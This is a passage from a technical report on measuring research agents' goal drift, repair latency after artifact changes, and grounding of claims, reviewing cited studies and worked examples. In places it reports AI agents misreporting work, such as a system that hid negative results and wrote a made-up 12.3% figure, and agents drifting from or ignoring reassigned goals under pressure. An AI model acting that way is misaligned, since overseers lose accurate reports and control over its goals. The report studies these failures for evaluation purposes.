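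The rate of one in 28 runs includes runs that had no compaction to recover from. The benchmark's statistics for each model imply that only 16 to 20 of the runs had any, so it would be better to divide by the number of compactions. For gpt-6.1-sol this gives 0 out of 28 compactions, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% per compaction.

The benchmark's design also protects against drift. Each run has 24 separate sessions, and the instructions at the start of each stage restate the task. In every round, the agent must also copy forward a full history of its hypotheses, including the failed ones. An agent that works in one long conversation has neither safeguard. Finally, the annotator was a language model, and no human had reviewed its labels. The 7.8% rate that Fei and colleagues found covers goal drift from any cause, in agents without this round-by-round structure.

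### How to detect drift

A drift detector needs a fixed statement of the goal, regular comparisons of the agent's actions with that goal, a threshold for raising an alarm, and a rule for deciding when the agent has returned to the goal.

The statement of the goal, or anchor, should contain the assigned question, the result that would answer it, and any method the agent must use. The agent should not be able to edit the anchor. If a person changes the assignment, the evaluator adds a new, dated version and compares later actions with it.

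At each check, the evaluator looks at the commits and commands since the last one and decides whether they served the anchor. The evaluator needs the agent's stated reason as well as the topic of the work, because work on training speed could serve a study of label noise if the experiments were too slow to finish. A language model can do the labelling if people check a sample. A method that needs less compute is to turn the anchor and the agent's text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculate how similar they are. But this mostly measures topic, so it would tend to miss method drift.

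A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but detects drift later. If the evaluator checks a 12-hour run every half hour, and 5% of checks on normal work exceed the threshold, a sound run would produce 1.2 false alarms on average. Requiring two suspicious checks in a row would reduce that average to about 0.06, if the checks are independent, but would delay each alarm by half an hour. In the example run, the checks at 6:30 and 7:00 would both show only work on training speed, so the alarm would go off at 7:00, half an hour before the agent itself noticed the problem.

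The return rule should be stricter than the alarm threshold. Otherwise, an agent close to the threshold would seem to leave the goal and return to it repeatedly. The rule should also depend on the agent's actions. The agent's journal entry at 7:30 shows that it noticed the drift, but its commits and commands show that it didn't return to the goal until 8:15.

### Experiments on goal drift

The controlled experiments on goal drift use tasks simpler than research. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while staff and investors sent messages pushing for profit instead. Every company suited one goal or the other, so the purchases showed which goal the agent was following.

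The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that went into goal-aligned companies in the baseline run and $\phi_e$ is the share in the test run, then drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that invests 80% correctly in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Comparing the two runs excludes mistakes that the agent would have made without the pressure. This correction would also be useful for research agents.

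All four models drifted to some extent. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when they were simply told to maximise profit, and were considerably lower when they were firmly told to pursue only that goal. In a second test, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its main one, much as a research agent has to return from a subtask. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 steps.

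Arike and colleagues also tested why agents drift. Filling the conversation with meaningless text of the same length caused much less drift than a real temporary phase, so distance from the original instructions is probably not the main cause. They suspect that the models imitate the pattern of their own earlier actions, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

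#### Inheriting drift from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They changed the score so that an agent could return to zero. At step $t$,

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money currently in goal-aligned companies, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in the others, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the share in the wrong companies.

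The earlier score adds up all investments since the start of the test, so an agent that drifted once can't get back to zero. Drift in a research run can likewise be measured cumulatively or by the agent's current state. The example agent spent 135 minutes away from its question. A cumulative measure would give 27% of the run so far when the agent returned at 8:15 and 19% at the end, while a current-state measure would fall to zero at 8:15. Only the current-state measure can show a recovery, but the cumulative measure better reflects how much time was lost to drift.

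Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning continued the drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer takeover test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps.

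This matters for research because agents often continue from another agent's files or a summary of an earlier session. An agent that stays on course in its own runs may not correct a record that has already drifted from the goal. However, the result of the first takeover test depends on a single GPT-4o mini transcript, which every model continued ten times. Menon and colleagues also found that the effect varied considerably when they moved the test to a simulated emergency room.

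In many of these runs, the models identified the right goal but only partly acted on it, putting new money into the right companies while keeping the wrong shares they already held. Arike and colleagues had found a similar gap between buying and selling, although in their tests the goals the models stated at the end generally matched their behaviour. An agent's statement that it is back on its goal is therefore weak evidence that it is. A research agent might likewise resume its original question but leave the results of the detour in its draft.

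Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini scored noticeably worse without an explicit instruction to also reinvest the money in its existing shares, and it followed the goal consistently once the prompt included one. An agent given vague instructions can appear to drift when it has only interpreted the task differently.

Keeping to the original goal can also be the wrong response. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the instructions halfway through. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. A detector that still measured drift from the old goal would have given them a perfect score.

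### Timing the departure and the return

In the example run, the agent left its research question at 6:00, noted this at 7:30, and returned to the question at 8:15. The detection latency is therefore 90 minutes, and the return took another 45, for a total of 135 minutes. The two delays need different remedies, since more frequent checks could shorten the detection latency but would do little to speed up the return once the agent has noticed the drift.

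If the run had ended at 8:00, the time to return would be censored, since the log would show only that it exceeded 120 minutes. Leaving out such cases would make agents seem to return faster than they do, because the slowest returns are the most likely to be cut off.

#### Mean time to recovery

Reliability engineers have a standard measure for this kind of delay. Mean time to recovery is the average time between a failure and the moment when the system works again. Barak Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts it to systems of several AI agents:

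$$\text{MTTR-A} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(t_r^{(j)} - t_f^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of faults, $t_f^{(j)}$ is the time when the system detects fault $j$, and $t_r^{(j)}$ is the time when it is working coherently again. Because the measurement starts at detection, the example run would score 45 minutes, and the 90 minutes of unnoticed drift would not be counted. The paper is inconsistent about this, since another of its formulas includes the time needed for detection.

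The accompanying experiment used a small program that searched a collection of news articles. It flagged drift when the cosine similarity between the query and the best match was below 0.6, or occasionally at random. It then chose one of four recovery actions. The median recovery time over 200 runs was 6.21 seconds. Retrying a tool took 4.46 seconds, making a new plan 5.94, returning to an earlier state 6.99, and asking a human for approval 12.22.

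We can learn almost nothing about research agents from these times, because they largely reflect delays programmed into the simulation. A real person would take longer than 12 seconds to approve a change to a research plan. The procedure adds up the delays in detecting drift, deciding what to do and acting, but it doesn't check whether the agents' work improved afterwards. The detector may not have found real drift either. All 200 runs led to a recovery action, and the queries were phrases such as "tool retries and backoff", which news articles would rarely match.

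One conclusion in the paper also conflicts with its own formulas. The paper reports an average of 6.73 seconds between faults and a "normalized recovery ratio" of $1 - 6.21/6.73 = 0.077$, which it presents as about 8% of the running time spent on recovery. But the ratio is a lower bound on the share of time the system works normally. By the paper's exact formula, that share is $6.73/(6.73+6.21)$, or 52%, so the system spent about 48% of its time recovering.

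#### Normal, disturbed and recovery phases

The follow-up by Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, has a more useful design. A Kalman filter is an engineering method that tracks a moving system by predicting each measurement and correcting itself by the error. The follow-up treats an agent's surprise at new evidence in a similar way. At each step, $\nu_t$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the evidence that the agent expected and the evidence it found. The drift score averages the squared surprise over the last $H$ steps:

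$$D_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\frac{\nu_{t-k}^2}{S}$$

where $S$ is a scaling constant taken from normal operation and $H$ is 3.

The experiment has three phases. In the normal phase, the agent answers questions by searching for text passages, and the alarm threshold is set at the 95th percentile of its drift scores. In the disturbed phase, which starts at step 5 of 30, the search tool receives a query for a different question. The recovery phase begins when the drift score exceeds the threshold. A controller then tries another way of searching, gives new evidence less weight, or partly restores an earlier state. The agent counts as having returned to its goal once the score falls to 85% of the threshold.

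The controller detected drift in 79% of 120 episodes, on average 7.8 steps after the disturbance began. It restored stability in only 3% of the detected cases, or about three episodes, and took an average of four steps to do so. As with the recovery latency of phone agents, this recovery time means little without the success rate.

Like the 6.21 seconds, the 3% doesn't carry over to research runs. The wrong queries never stopped, so the agent had little chance of returning to normal, whereas the agent in the example run only had to resume its original work. The rate also depended heavily on the controller. It rose to 19% when the controller no longer reduced the weight of new evidence and fell to zero when the controller couldn't try another way of searching. The agent was a simple test program with a fixed 30-step loop and wasn't designed to answer the questions well.

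Or's most useful result is that an agent's drift score can fall while the agent moves further from its original question. Without the controller, the agent gradually adjusted its expectations to the wrong evidence, and its score fell because that evidence no longer surprised it. Only a separate measure, which compared the agent's current state with its state at the start, revealed the drift. The same could happen in a research run if the evaluator compared the agent's actions with its latest plan, because an agent that keeps rewriting its plan to match what it is doing would never seem to drift.

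### From a warning to a changed plan

Wang and colleagues measure the delay between an agent noticing a problem and acting on it. They count the delay in iterations, where one iteration is a full round of planning, experiments, writing and review. They searched the files of past SIBYL projects for warnings that led to a change in a plan, a claim or one of the system's rules, and counted a case only if the files connect the warning to the change. They found eight such cases, with a median delay of one iteration and a maximum of three.

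In one project on a new training method, reviews in iteration 13 found an unstable controller, faulty comparisons and negative results that the paper had hidden. In iteration 14, SIBYL repaired the controller, ran nine stability tests and narrowed its claims. It also changed the order of its experiments, having spent 54 minutes on a pilot before finding that a supposed shortcut made the program 15.2 times slower. It noted that a ten-minute speed test could have revealed this earlier.

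The length of the longest delay depends on which iterations are taken as its start and end. In a project on how language models represent concepts, SIBYL's reviews repeatedly recommended a script to compare the numbers in the paper with the raw data. By iteration 8 they had recommended it nine times, and the paper contained a made-up figure of 12.3% where the data gave 0.0%. SIBYL then made the check a requirement for further writing, but it didn't build the script until iteration 11. The delay is three iterations if counted from the ninth recommendation, but five if counted from iteration 6, by which time the repeated recommendations had already begun. The end point is also ambiguous, because the plan changed well before anyone could use the script.

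The eight delays do not all reflect the agent's judgement. In one case, the delay was zero because an automatic rule sent the project back to the review stage when a review score was missing. This shows that the rule worked, but it is not evidence that the agent responds quickly to warnings.

The eight cases can't show how often SIBYL acts on warnings, because Wang and colleagues selected only warnings that led to a change. The median delay of the eight would be one iteration whether there had been ten warnings in total, most of which SIBYL acted on, or 400, nearly all of which it ignored. SIBYL certainly ignored some warnings, since one test configuration left behind action plans that nobody enforced. Long delays are also harder to find, because a warning from iteration 9 of an 11-iteration project can't have a recorded delay of more than two iterations.

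Wang and colleagues present the cases only as evidence that the files make such changes traceable, and they note that they developed the system and the measure together. To estimate a rate, independent annotators would have to list every warning before knowing its outcome, then follow each one until the agent acted or the project ended. Warnings still open when the project ended would count as censored, with their waiting times measured up to that point.

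## Measuring how long repair takes after an artifact changes

Repair latency is the time from when an artifact changes until everything that depends on it is consistent again. When the agent in the example run fixed its evaluation script at 5:00, the results table, the figure, the abstract and the plan file became stale, but nothing crashed.

Rerunning the code doesn't reveal whether the written claims match it. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 research repositories produced by AI agents. It reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of them, but in eight of those 33 the claims and the code disagreed. Because the audit covered finished repositories, it can't show whether an agent changed the code without updating the text or whether the two never matched.

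Stale files can also mislead an agent without causing an error. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes an experiment with coding agents whose instruction files contained an outdated reference, a corrected one or none. In two of three cases, the outdated reference changed what the agents did. For example, it led them to a test command that appeared to succeed but ran no tests. The experiment found no difference in task success.

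### From a changed file to a list of delays

To measure repair latency, an evaluator works through five steps:

1. Draw a dependency graph, in which a link leads from each artifact to whatever the agent derived from it. In the example run, links lead from the script to the results table, from the table to the figure, from the figure to the abstract, and from the script to the plan.
2. Mark the change, with its time and the new version of the artifact.
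3. Follow the links to list everything that depends on the changed artifact, directly or through other artifacts.
4. For each item on the list, find the time at which it agrees with the current version of everything it depends on.
5. Find the time at which the whole list is consistent.

If the change happens at $t_0$ and artifact $a$ is consistent again at $t_a$, the delay for that artifact and the delay for the whole record are

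$$L_a = t_a - t_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{record}} = \max_a L_a$$

The log supplies many of the links between artifacts, but people have to judge the rest. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking what would have to happen to one artifact if another turned out to be invalid and nothing else changed. A sentence in the abstract that quotes an accuracy would have to change, but one that introduces label noise would not. The team has not yet tested how well annotators agree on the answers. Evaluators also have to agree on whether to count files or sentences, because otherwise an abstract with five stale sentences could count once in one study and five times in another.

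An edit counts as a repair only if it makes the artifact consistent. If the agent had redrawn the figure at 5:20, it would have used the old table, and the figure would still have been stale. An artifact can also become consistent without an edit, because a change upstream doesn't always alter the result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, use this to avoid unnecessary work. In one of their tests, a program diagnosed faults in rotating machinery. Its diagnosis stayed the same at any motor speed from 1,470 to 1,510 revolutions per minute, so a change from 1,490 to 1,502 didn't require a new diagnosis.

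A claim such as "the classifier beats the baseline" might likewise still be true after the script is corrected. Its repair delay should end when the agent checks the claim against the new results. If the log contains no such check, the agent may have forgotten the claim and been lucky that it still held.

### Repair latency in the example run

The four artifacts that depend on the script have the following delays, in minutes.

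| Artifact | Consistent again | Delay since the change | Delay since its source was ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results table | 5:40 | 40 | 40 |
| Figure | 7:00 | 120 | 80 |
| Abstract | 10:30 | 330 | 210 |
| Plan file | Not by 12:00 | More than 420 | More than 420 |

The agent couldn't redraw the figure correctly until it had updated the table, so 40 of the figure's 120 minutes of delay came from the table. The last column excludes such inherited delays. After correcting the figure, the agent left the old number in the abstract for another 210 minutes. It spent the first 75 of those minutes on its detour into training speed, so goal drift and repair latency can partly measure the same problem.

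The plan file's delay is censored at 420 minutes. Dropping it would give an average of 163 minutes, which would make the agent's repairs look faster than they were. The same method would give an average of 40 minutes to an agent that repaired only the table and abandoned the rest.

#### The Kaplan-Meier method

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered, and their standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier method. It estimates the share of artifacts that are still stale after a time $t$:

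$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here the $t_i$ are the delays at which repairs occurred, $d_i$ is the number of artifacts repaired at $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that were still stale and under observation just before $t_i$.

In the example, all four artifacts are stale at the start. The repair at 40 minutes lowers the share still stale to $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. At 120 minutes, one of the remaining three becomes consistent, so the share falls to $0.75 \times 2/3 = 0.50$. The repair at 330 minutes halves it to 0.25, where it stays until the run ends.

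The median delay is 120 minutes, the first time the share drops to one half. The share stays at exactly one half until 330 minutes, so some statistics programs would report the midpoint, 225 minutes.

An ordinary mean is impossible because nobody knows how long the plan would have stayed stale. The restricted mean is the average time an artifact was stale within a fixed limit, here 420 minutes, and equals the area under the curve:

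$$40 \times 1 + 80 \times 0.75 + 210 \times 0.50 + 90 \times 0.25 = 227.5$$

With a single change and a single end time, this is the same as counting the plan's delay as exactly 420 minutes and averaging the four numbers. The Kaplan-Meier method becomes more useful when changes happen at different times. Suppose the agent had also changed a data file at 11:00 and left one dependent file unrepaired, so that its delay was censored at 60 minutes. The method would count that file among the stale ones at 40 minutes but exclude it at 120, after observation had ended. The shares would then be 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27, the restricted mean would rise to 240 minutes, and the median would rise from 120 to 330. Because one additional file can change a single run's median this much, evaluators should pool many runs.

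The method assumes that when observation ends is unrelated to how soon the repair would have come. A fixed 12-hour limit roughly satisfies this assumption, but letting the agent decide when it is finished violates it, because the agent stops when it plans no more repairs. For such agents, the share of artifacts never repaired is more informative than an estimated delay. Repairs within one run also depend on each other, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole runs, not single artifacts.

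The record as a whole never becomes consistent, so its delay is more than 420 minutes. This measure is strict because a single forgotten file is enough to produce that result, but the median delay of 120 minutes would hide that file.

### Decisions taken on stale information

A stale artifact does the most harm if the agent acts on it before repairing it. Evaluators can count the decisions in which the agent used a stale artifact and report them as a share of all decisions made while any artifact was stale. In the example run, the plan was stale when the agent switched to training speed at 6:00 and when it returned to its question at 8:15. The log doesn't show the agent opening the plan or any other stale artifact before either decision, so the confirmed count is zero out of two.

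*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) shows why such a count is worthwhile. Two coding models were given a test report from an earlier version of a program and falsely told that it described the current version. In one task, the faulty version of a cipher had shifted letters by 12 places, and the corrected version shifted them by 4. The smaller model changed the shift back to 12 in all five repeats. Stale reports led the larger model to break working code in 12 of 27 tasks, although it also failed at least two of those tasks in the control condition.

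#### Old file contents in the conversation

An agent can act on stale information without opening a stale file, because the text of every file it has read stays in its conversation. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define this precisely. An observation $o_i$ from resource $R$ is stale at step $j$ if it is still in the conversation and

$$o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

where $\text{read}_j(R)$ is what the agent would get by reading the resource again. In their example, an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 in the file. Asked about an order of 60, the agent wrongly says that it doesn't qualify.

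Their remedy, Concord, links each piece of text in the conversation to the file it came from. When the file changes, Concord either replaces the old text or removes it and makes the agent read the file again. They tested it on 40 questions that the agent could answer from documents in a folder. Each folder contained a false sentence, which the test program corrected as soon as the agent had read it. The table gives the number of correct answers.

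| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A warning that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A required comparison of old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models got all 40 right when the files were correct from the start, so the errors came from the stale text. The warnings helped mainly when the agent reread the file. After seeing a warning, GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only two of the eight where it did not. A logged warning is therefore not enough to establish that the agent made a repair.

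These agents answered questions and did no research. Concord also detected only edits made with one tool, and it doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions that were based on the old text. In the example run, it could have refreshed the agent's copy of the script, but the plan file would still have been stale.

*SWE-Shift* (2026) includes a group of coding tasks in which evidence goes out of date during the work, and the agent must obtain current evidence before it edits anything or accepts the result. All 17 systems scored 0% on this group. Very strict grading might partly explain these scores, but the best score on a different kind of change was 63.5%, so agents can solve some of the benchmark's other tasks.

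A harness can also catch stale decisions just before they take effect. Li, Liu and colleagues record the version of every input when a calculation starts and compare it with the version at the moment of action. In a test with 1,200 purchase proposals, this check blocked 47 because a permission had changed in the meantime. A research harness could run the same check before each experiment and before submission, and so count stale decisions automatically.

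### Missing links in the dependency graph

Every number so far depends on a correct graph. The Transactional Research Ledger, which Kumar and colleagues built for research agents, maintains such a graph during the run. When evidence changes, the ledger updates the status of every dependent claim, decision and manuscript sentence in a private copy of the record, checks the result against fixed rules, and saves either all the updates or none. It also blocks the export of a manuscript that still contains stale statements.

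Simple links can't express how a claim depends on its evidence. A claim might need both an experiment and its control, or it might rest on either of two independent experiments. Both cases look the same in a graph with two links. The ledger therefore stores support sets, which are groups of evidence that are sufficient together. A claim $c$ is "live", meaning that its recorded support is intact, if

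$$\Big(\exists S \in \mathcal{S}(c)\ \ \forall e \in S:\ \text{live}(e)\Big)\ \land\ \Big(\forall e \in R(c) \cup D(c):\ \text{live}(e)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the collection of support sets, at least one of which must be completely intact. $R(c)$ holds evidence the claim always needs, such as a shared dataset. $D(c)$ holds items that are not evidence but require a new check when they change, such as an analysis script. The ledger doesn't show whether the claim is true or the experiment is well designed.

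The team tested this on artificial research records in which a program withdrew evidence 815 times. With a correct graph, the ledger found every affected claim and raised no false alarms. A version with only simple links found 20.5% of the affected claims. Marking everything downstream as stale found them all, but also wrongly marked 30.3% of the claims that still had intact alternative support. Since the same program generated both the records and the correct answers, these results show that the software applies its rules correctly. The percentages would be different for real research.

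The more important test damaged the graph on purpose. It measured how many invalid manuscript sentences escaped, meaning that the ledger still allowed them.

| Error in the graph | Invalid sentences that escaped |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% of links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of links missing | 24.2% |
| 50% of links missing | 80.9% |
| Joint requirements all recorded as separate alternatives | 57.1% |
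| 10% false links added | 23.4% |
| 30% false links added | 61.2% |

Missing links do disproportionate damage because a change often has to travel along several links in a row. In the example run, three links lead from the script to the abstract. If each has a 5% chance of being absent, the chance that the change fails to reach the abstract is $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%. False links can make a claim appear to have another source of support, so the claim stays live after it has lost its real evidence.

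*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger effect in the stored memory of agents that use tools. Its system, MemoRepair, traces which summaries, saved results and procedures depend on a source that has changed. Losing 1% of the links left 17.7% of the affected items in use, and losing 5% left 61.8%. These figures are close to what we would expect if each item depended on 19 links, all of which had to be present. The damage therefore seems to depend heavily on how long and interconnected the dependency chains are, which nobody has measured for real research runs.

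An evaluator who relies on the graph can't see these errors. In a separate test by Kumar and colleagues, the ledger showed no escaped invalid claims, however many links were missing, while the true rate matched the share of missing links. Missing links also distort repair latency. Without the link to the plan file, the example record would appear fully consistent at 10:30, with an average delay of 163 minutes, so an agent that records fewer dependencies would get a better score. To guard against this, people who haven't seen the agent's graph should draw their own for a sample of runs, and the evaluator should report what share of those links the agent recorded.

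### How completely agents repair a record

*Can AI Agents Detect and Repair Artifact Drift in Network Experiments?* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether agents finish a repair. Its benchmark, NetArtifactBench, contains 52 records of computer-network experiments, based on material from four open-source projects. Each record includes evidence, a report and a list of claims. The researchers planted inconsistencies in every record and left other claims valid.

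An agent passes only if it finds every fault, completes every repair, leaves the valid claims intact, and returns readable files with correct references to the evidence. A program checks all of this without a language model. The team tested 23 combinations of harness, model and settings five times on each record. Of the 5,980 outputs, 65.3% passed.

The records have five levels of difficulty. The table shows the pass rates for the three harnesses.

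| Level | What the repair requires | Codex | Cursor | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct one visible contradiction | 98.9% | 93.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | Correct several and keep the valid claims | 97.8% | 86.5% | 49.3% |
| 3 | Follow a stated relation between parts of the record | 78.0% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| 4 | Carry one correction into several artifacts | 49.3% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| 5 | Work out a relation that the record doesn't state | 26.3% | 28.4% | 17.0% |

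Level 4 is closest to the example run, where one corrected script affects four other files. Even the agents in Codex completed such a repair only about half the time. Agents attempted two of the hardest records 115 times each and never passed either one.

The differences between the columns probably come more from the models than from the harnesses. OpenCode ran two small models that passed only 1.2% and 15.4% of the time, while GPT-5.4 passed 71.2% of the time in Codex and 72.7% in Cursor. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting in Codex from lowest to highest increased its pass rate from 73.1% to 81.9%.

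Many failed outputs were partly right. On level 5, the agents in Codex carried out 59.6% of the required repairs on average, although only 26.3% of their outputs passed. Of all failed outputs, only 3.9% kept the planted false conclusion, while 47.9% left out information the report had to contain and 22.6% contained data the checking program couldn't read. The pass rate therefore understates how often agents corrected the substance of the error.

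About a third of the failed outputs (33.6%) damaged valid content. In one case, the agent deleted an unsupported generalisation together with the correct statement of what the experiment had tested. A latency measure that stopped at the first edit would reward such careless repairs, so the clock should stop only when a check confirms that the artifact is consistent. Chance also affects the results, since in 27.7% of agent-record pairs, some of the five attempts passed and others failed.

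NetArtifactBench measures how complete a repair is, not how long it takes. Its general-purpose agents received a finished record and instructions to repair it. They had not run the experiments or made the change that caused the inconsistency. A research agent in the middle of a run also has to notice that a repair is needed, which may well be harder.

### Time to safety and time to repair

An agent can make a stale artifact safe by withdrawing it from use, long before repairing it. If the example agent had marked the abstract "do not use" at 5:00, nobody would have relied on the old number, even though the repair took until 10:30. Evaluators should therefore report the time to safety separately from the time to repair.

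MemoRepair first withdraws everything that depends on the changed source, then rebuilds what it can and returns each item to use only after checking it. Zhao and colleagues found that six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use. With a complete graph, MemoRepair leaves none, although this follows from its design and is not an experimental finding. However, many withdrawn items never return. After corrections in one collection of tool-use tasks, MemoRepair restored 45.1% of the items it considered for repair. Skipping the withdrawal cut the repair time by about half but left every affected item in use during the repair. Zhao and colleagues report repair times only as ratios, not in seconds.

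*TRW* (Chang, 2026) measures repair times in a simulated flood rescue, where a decision becomes stale when, for example, a route closes after the boat has left. Chang compares a method that repairs only the decisions that depend on the changed information with one that replans everything. The targeted method was 80.7 seconds faster on average and left the same number of unresolved violations. Of its 97 repairs, ten were unfinished when the mission ended, seven because of technical failures and three because time ran out. Chang reports these separately as a failure rate of 10.3%.

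The published times use very different clocks:

| Source | What the researchers tested | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 13 real software corrections, with a simple program in place of an agent | The ledger begins to replace the old evidence | The ledger has marked the claim as unsupported | 9.6 milliseconds (median) |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Automated workflows, such as fault diagnosis | An input changes | The result is consistent | 380 milliseconds with a full rerun, 120 with a simple cache, 65 with their method |
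| Chang | Simulated flood rescue | The system detects the problem | The plan is valid again | 70 to 391 seconds (means of four conditions) |

The 9.6 milliseconds measure time to safety. They cover only the ledger's bookkeeping and exclude the work of producing a new result, which took about three seconds even for these tiny programs. The 13 corrections had real effects, and one changed a predicted probability from 0.700 to 0.206. But the developers entered all the links between evidence and claims, so the test can't show whether an agent would have recorded them.

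Li, Liu and colleagues measure the time from the change to a consistent result, which comes closest to repair latency as defined here. In their summary, they present the three times as results for all their workflows, but the times probably apply only to fault diagnosis. The method saved about 4.2 seconds per update in business reporting, which would be impossible if a full rerun there took 380 milliseconds.

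Chang measures repair time from when a change is detected, which leaves out the delay before detection. Missions that adapted their checks to the risk completed repairs an average of 241 seconds sooner after detection than missions with fixed checks, but they detected changes an average of 169 seconds later. If the two averages can be combined, the advantage measured from the change itself is only about 72 seconds.

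None of these three studies timed a real research agent. Among the works in this section, only *Beyond the Text* examined what research agents had produced, and it measured no delays. The closest timings from an actual research system are the eight delays that Wang and colleagues found in SIBYL's files. They counted these delays in iterations and selected them because a repair had followed.

Kumar and colleagues have specified but not run a study that would begin to fill this gap. It would use at least 60 real corrections from at least 15 software repositories. An agent would first produce results and claims with the old version of the software, and the researchers would then introduce the correction. Two annotators, without seeing the ledger's output, would label the claims, decisions and sentences that the correction affects. If their agreement on the links has a kappa below 0.6, the team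 will treat its definition of a dependency as too vague and revise it. The planned outcomes include the share of stale sentences that escape and the "time-to-safe-state". If that term means the same as in the 13-case test, it will cover only the time until the ledger has marked the affected claims, and the time the agent needs to correct them will require a separate measurement.

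## Measuring when claims are tied to evidence

A claim can lose support when something it depends on changes, or lack support from the moment the agent writes it. A claim is grounded when the record links it to evidence that supports it at the stated strength. In the example run, the agent looked at the evidence for claim A before writing the claim, looked at the evidence for claim B only after writing it, and never looked at the evidence for claim C.

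### What it takes to ground a claim

The evidence a claim needs depends on its type. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper about a research system of the same name, distinguishes four types of claim.

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | An earlier paper showed X | The paper exists, and its content fits the description |
| Numerical | The method reaches 87.3% | A recorded output, such as a log, that contains the number |
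| Methodological | The model has three layers | Code that does what the text describes |
| Conclusion | The method beats the baseline by 5% | Other grounded claims, with sound reasoning from them to the conclusion |

The words "at the stated strength" are needed because evidence often supports only a weaker version of a claim. If dropping suspicious training examples raised accuracy by four points on one dataset, that result would support reporting the four-point gain, but not claiming that the method makes classifiers robust to label noise. Ding and colleagues see this kind of overstatement as a recurring failure in the literature on research agents. The most solid part of a result, such as a passed test, lends credibility to an interpretation that nobody has checked. Evaluators should therefore split a sentence that combines a result with an interpretation into separate claims and judge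 each one on its own.

### Why the timing matters

Suppose claim B in the example run is that deleting suspicious examples works better than correcting their labels, and the agent runs only deletion experiments from 4:00 until it opens the evidence at 9:00. The agent takes the same risk whether or not the evidence supports the claim. If it does, the report will be correct, but if it doesn't, the agent has spent five hours on the weaker approach.

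*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an early claim misled a deep-research agent, a system that answers difficult questions by searching the web. The agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of conditions, including the number of high breaks by each player and the year the loser turned professional. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking the full list, then spent its searches on that match and its referee. When it needed the year the loser turned professional, it used the winner's. It never reconsidered its choice of match and failed the task.

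### Lags and shares

"Grounding timeliness" has no settled definition, but the timestamps in the log are enough for a workable one. Let $w_c$ be the time at which the agent first writes claim $c$. Let $e_c$ be the earliest time at which it has inspected evidence that supports the claim at the stated strength. The grounding lag is

$$G_c = \max(0,\ e_c - w_c)$$

For a run with $N$ claims that ends at time $T$, the share of claims grounded when written and the share grounded at the end are

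$$P_{\text{written}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\mathbf{1}[e_c \le w_c] \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{end}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\mathbf{1}[e_c \le T]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the agent never inspects suitable evidence, neither condition holds, and the lag is censored at $T - w_c$.

Assuming that the evidence for A and B does support them, the example run gives these results:

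| Claim | Written | Evidence opened | Lag in minutes | Grounded when written | Grounded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3:00 | 2:30 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4:00 | 9:00 | 300 | No | Yes |
| C | 6:00 | Never | More than 360 | No | No |

One of the three claims was grounded when written, and two were grounded at the end. An evaluator who checks only the final state can't tell claims A and B apart. Leaving out claim C gives an average lag of 150 minutes, while counting its lag as exactly 360 minutes gives 220, a lower bound on the average. The Kaplan-Meier median is 300 minutes.

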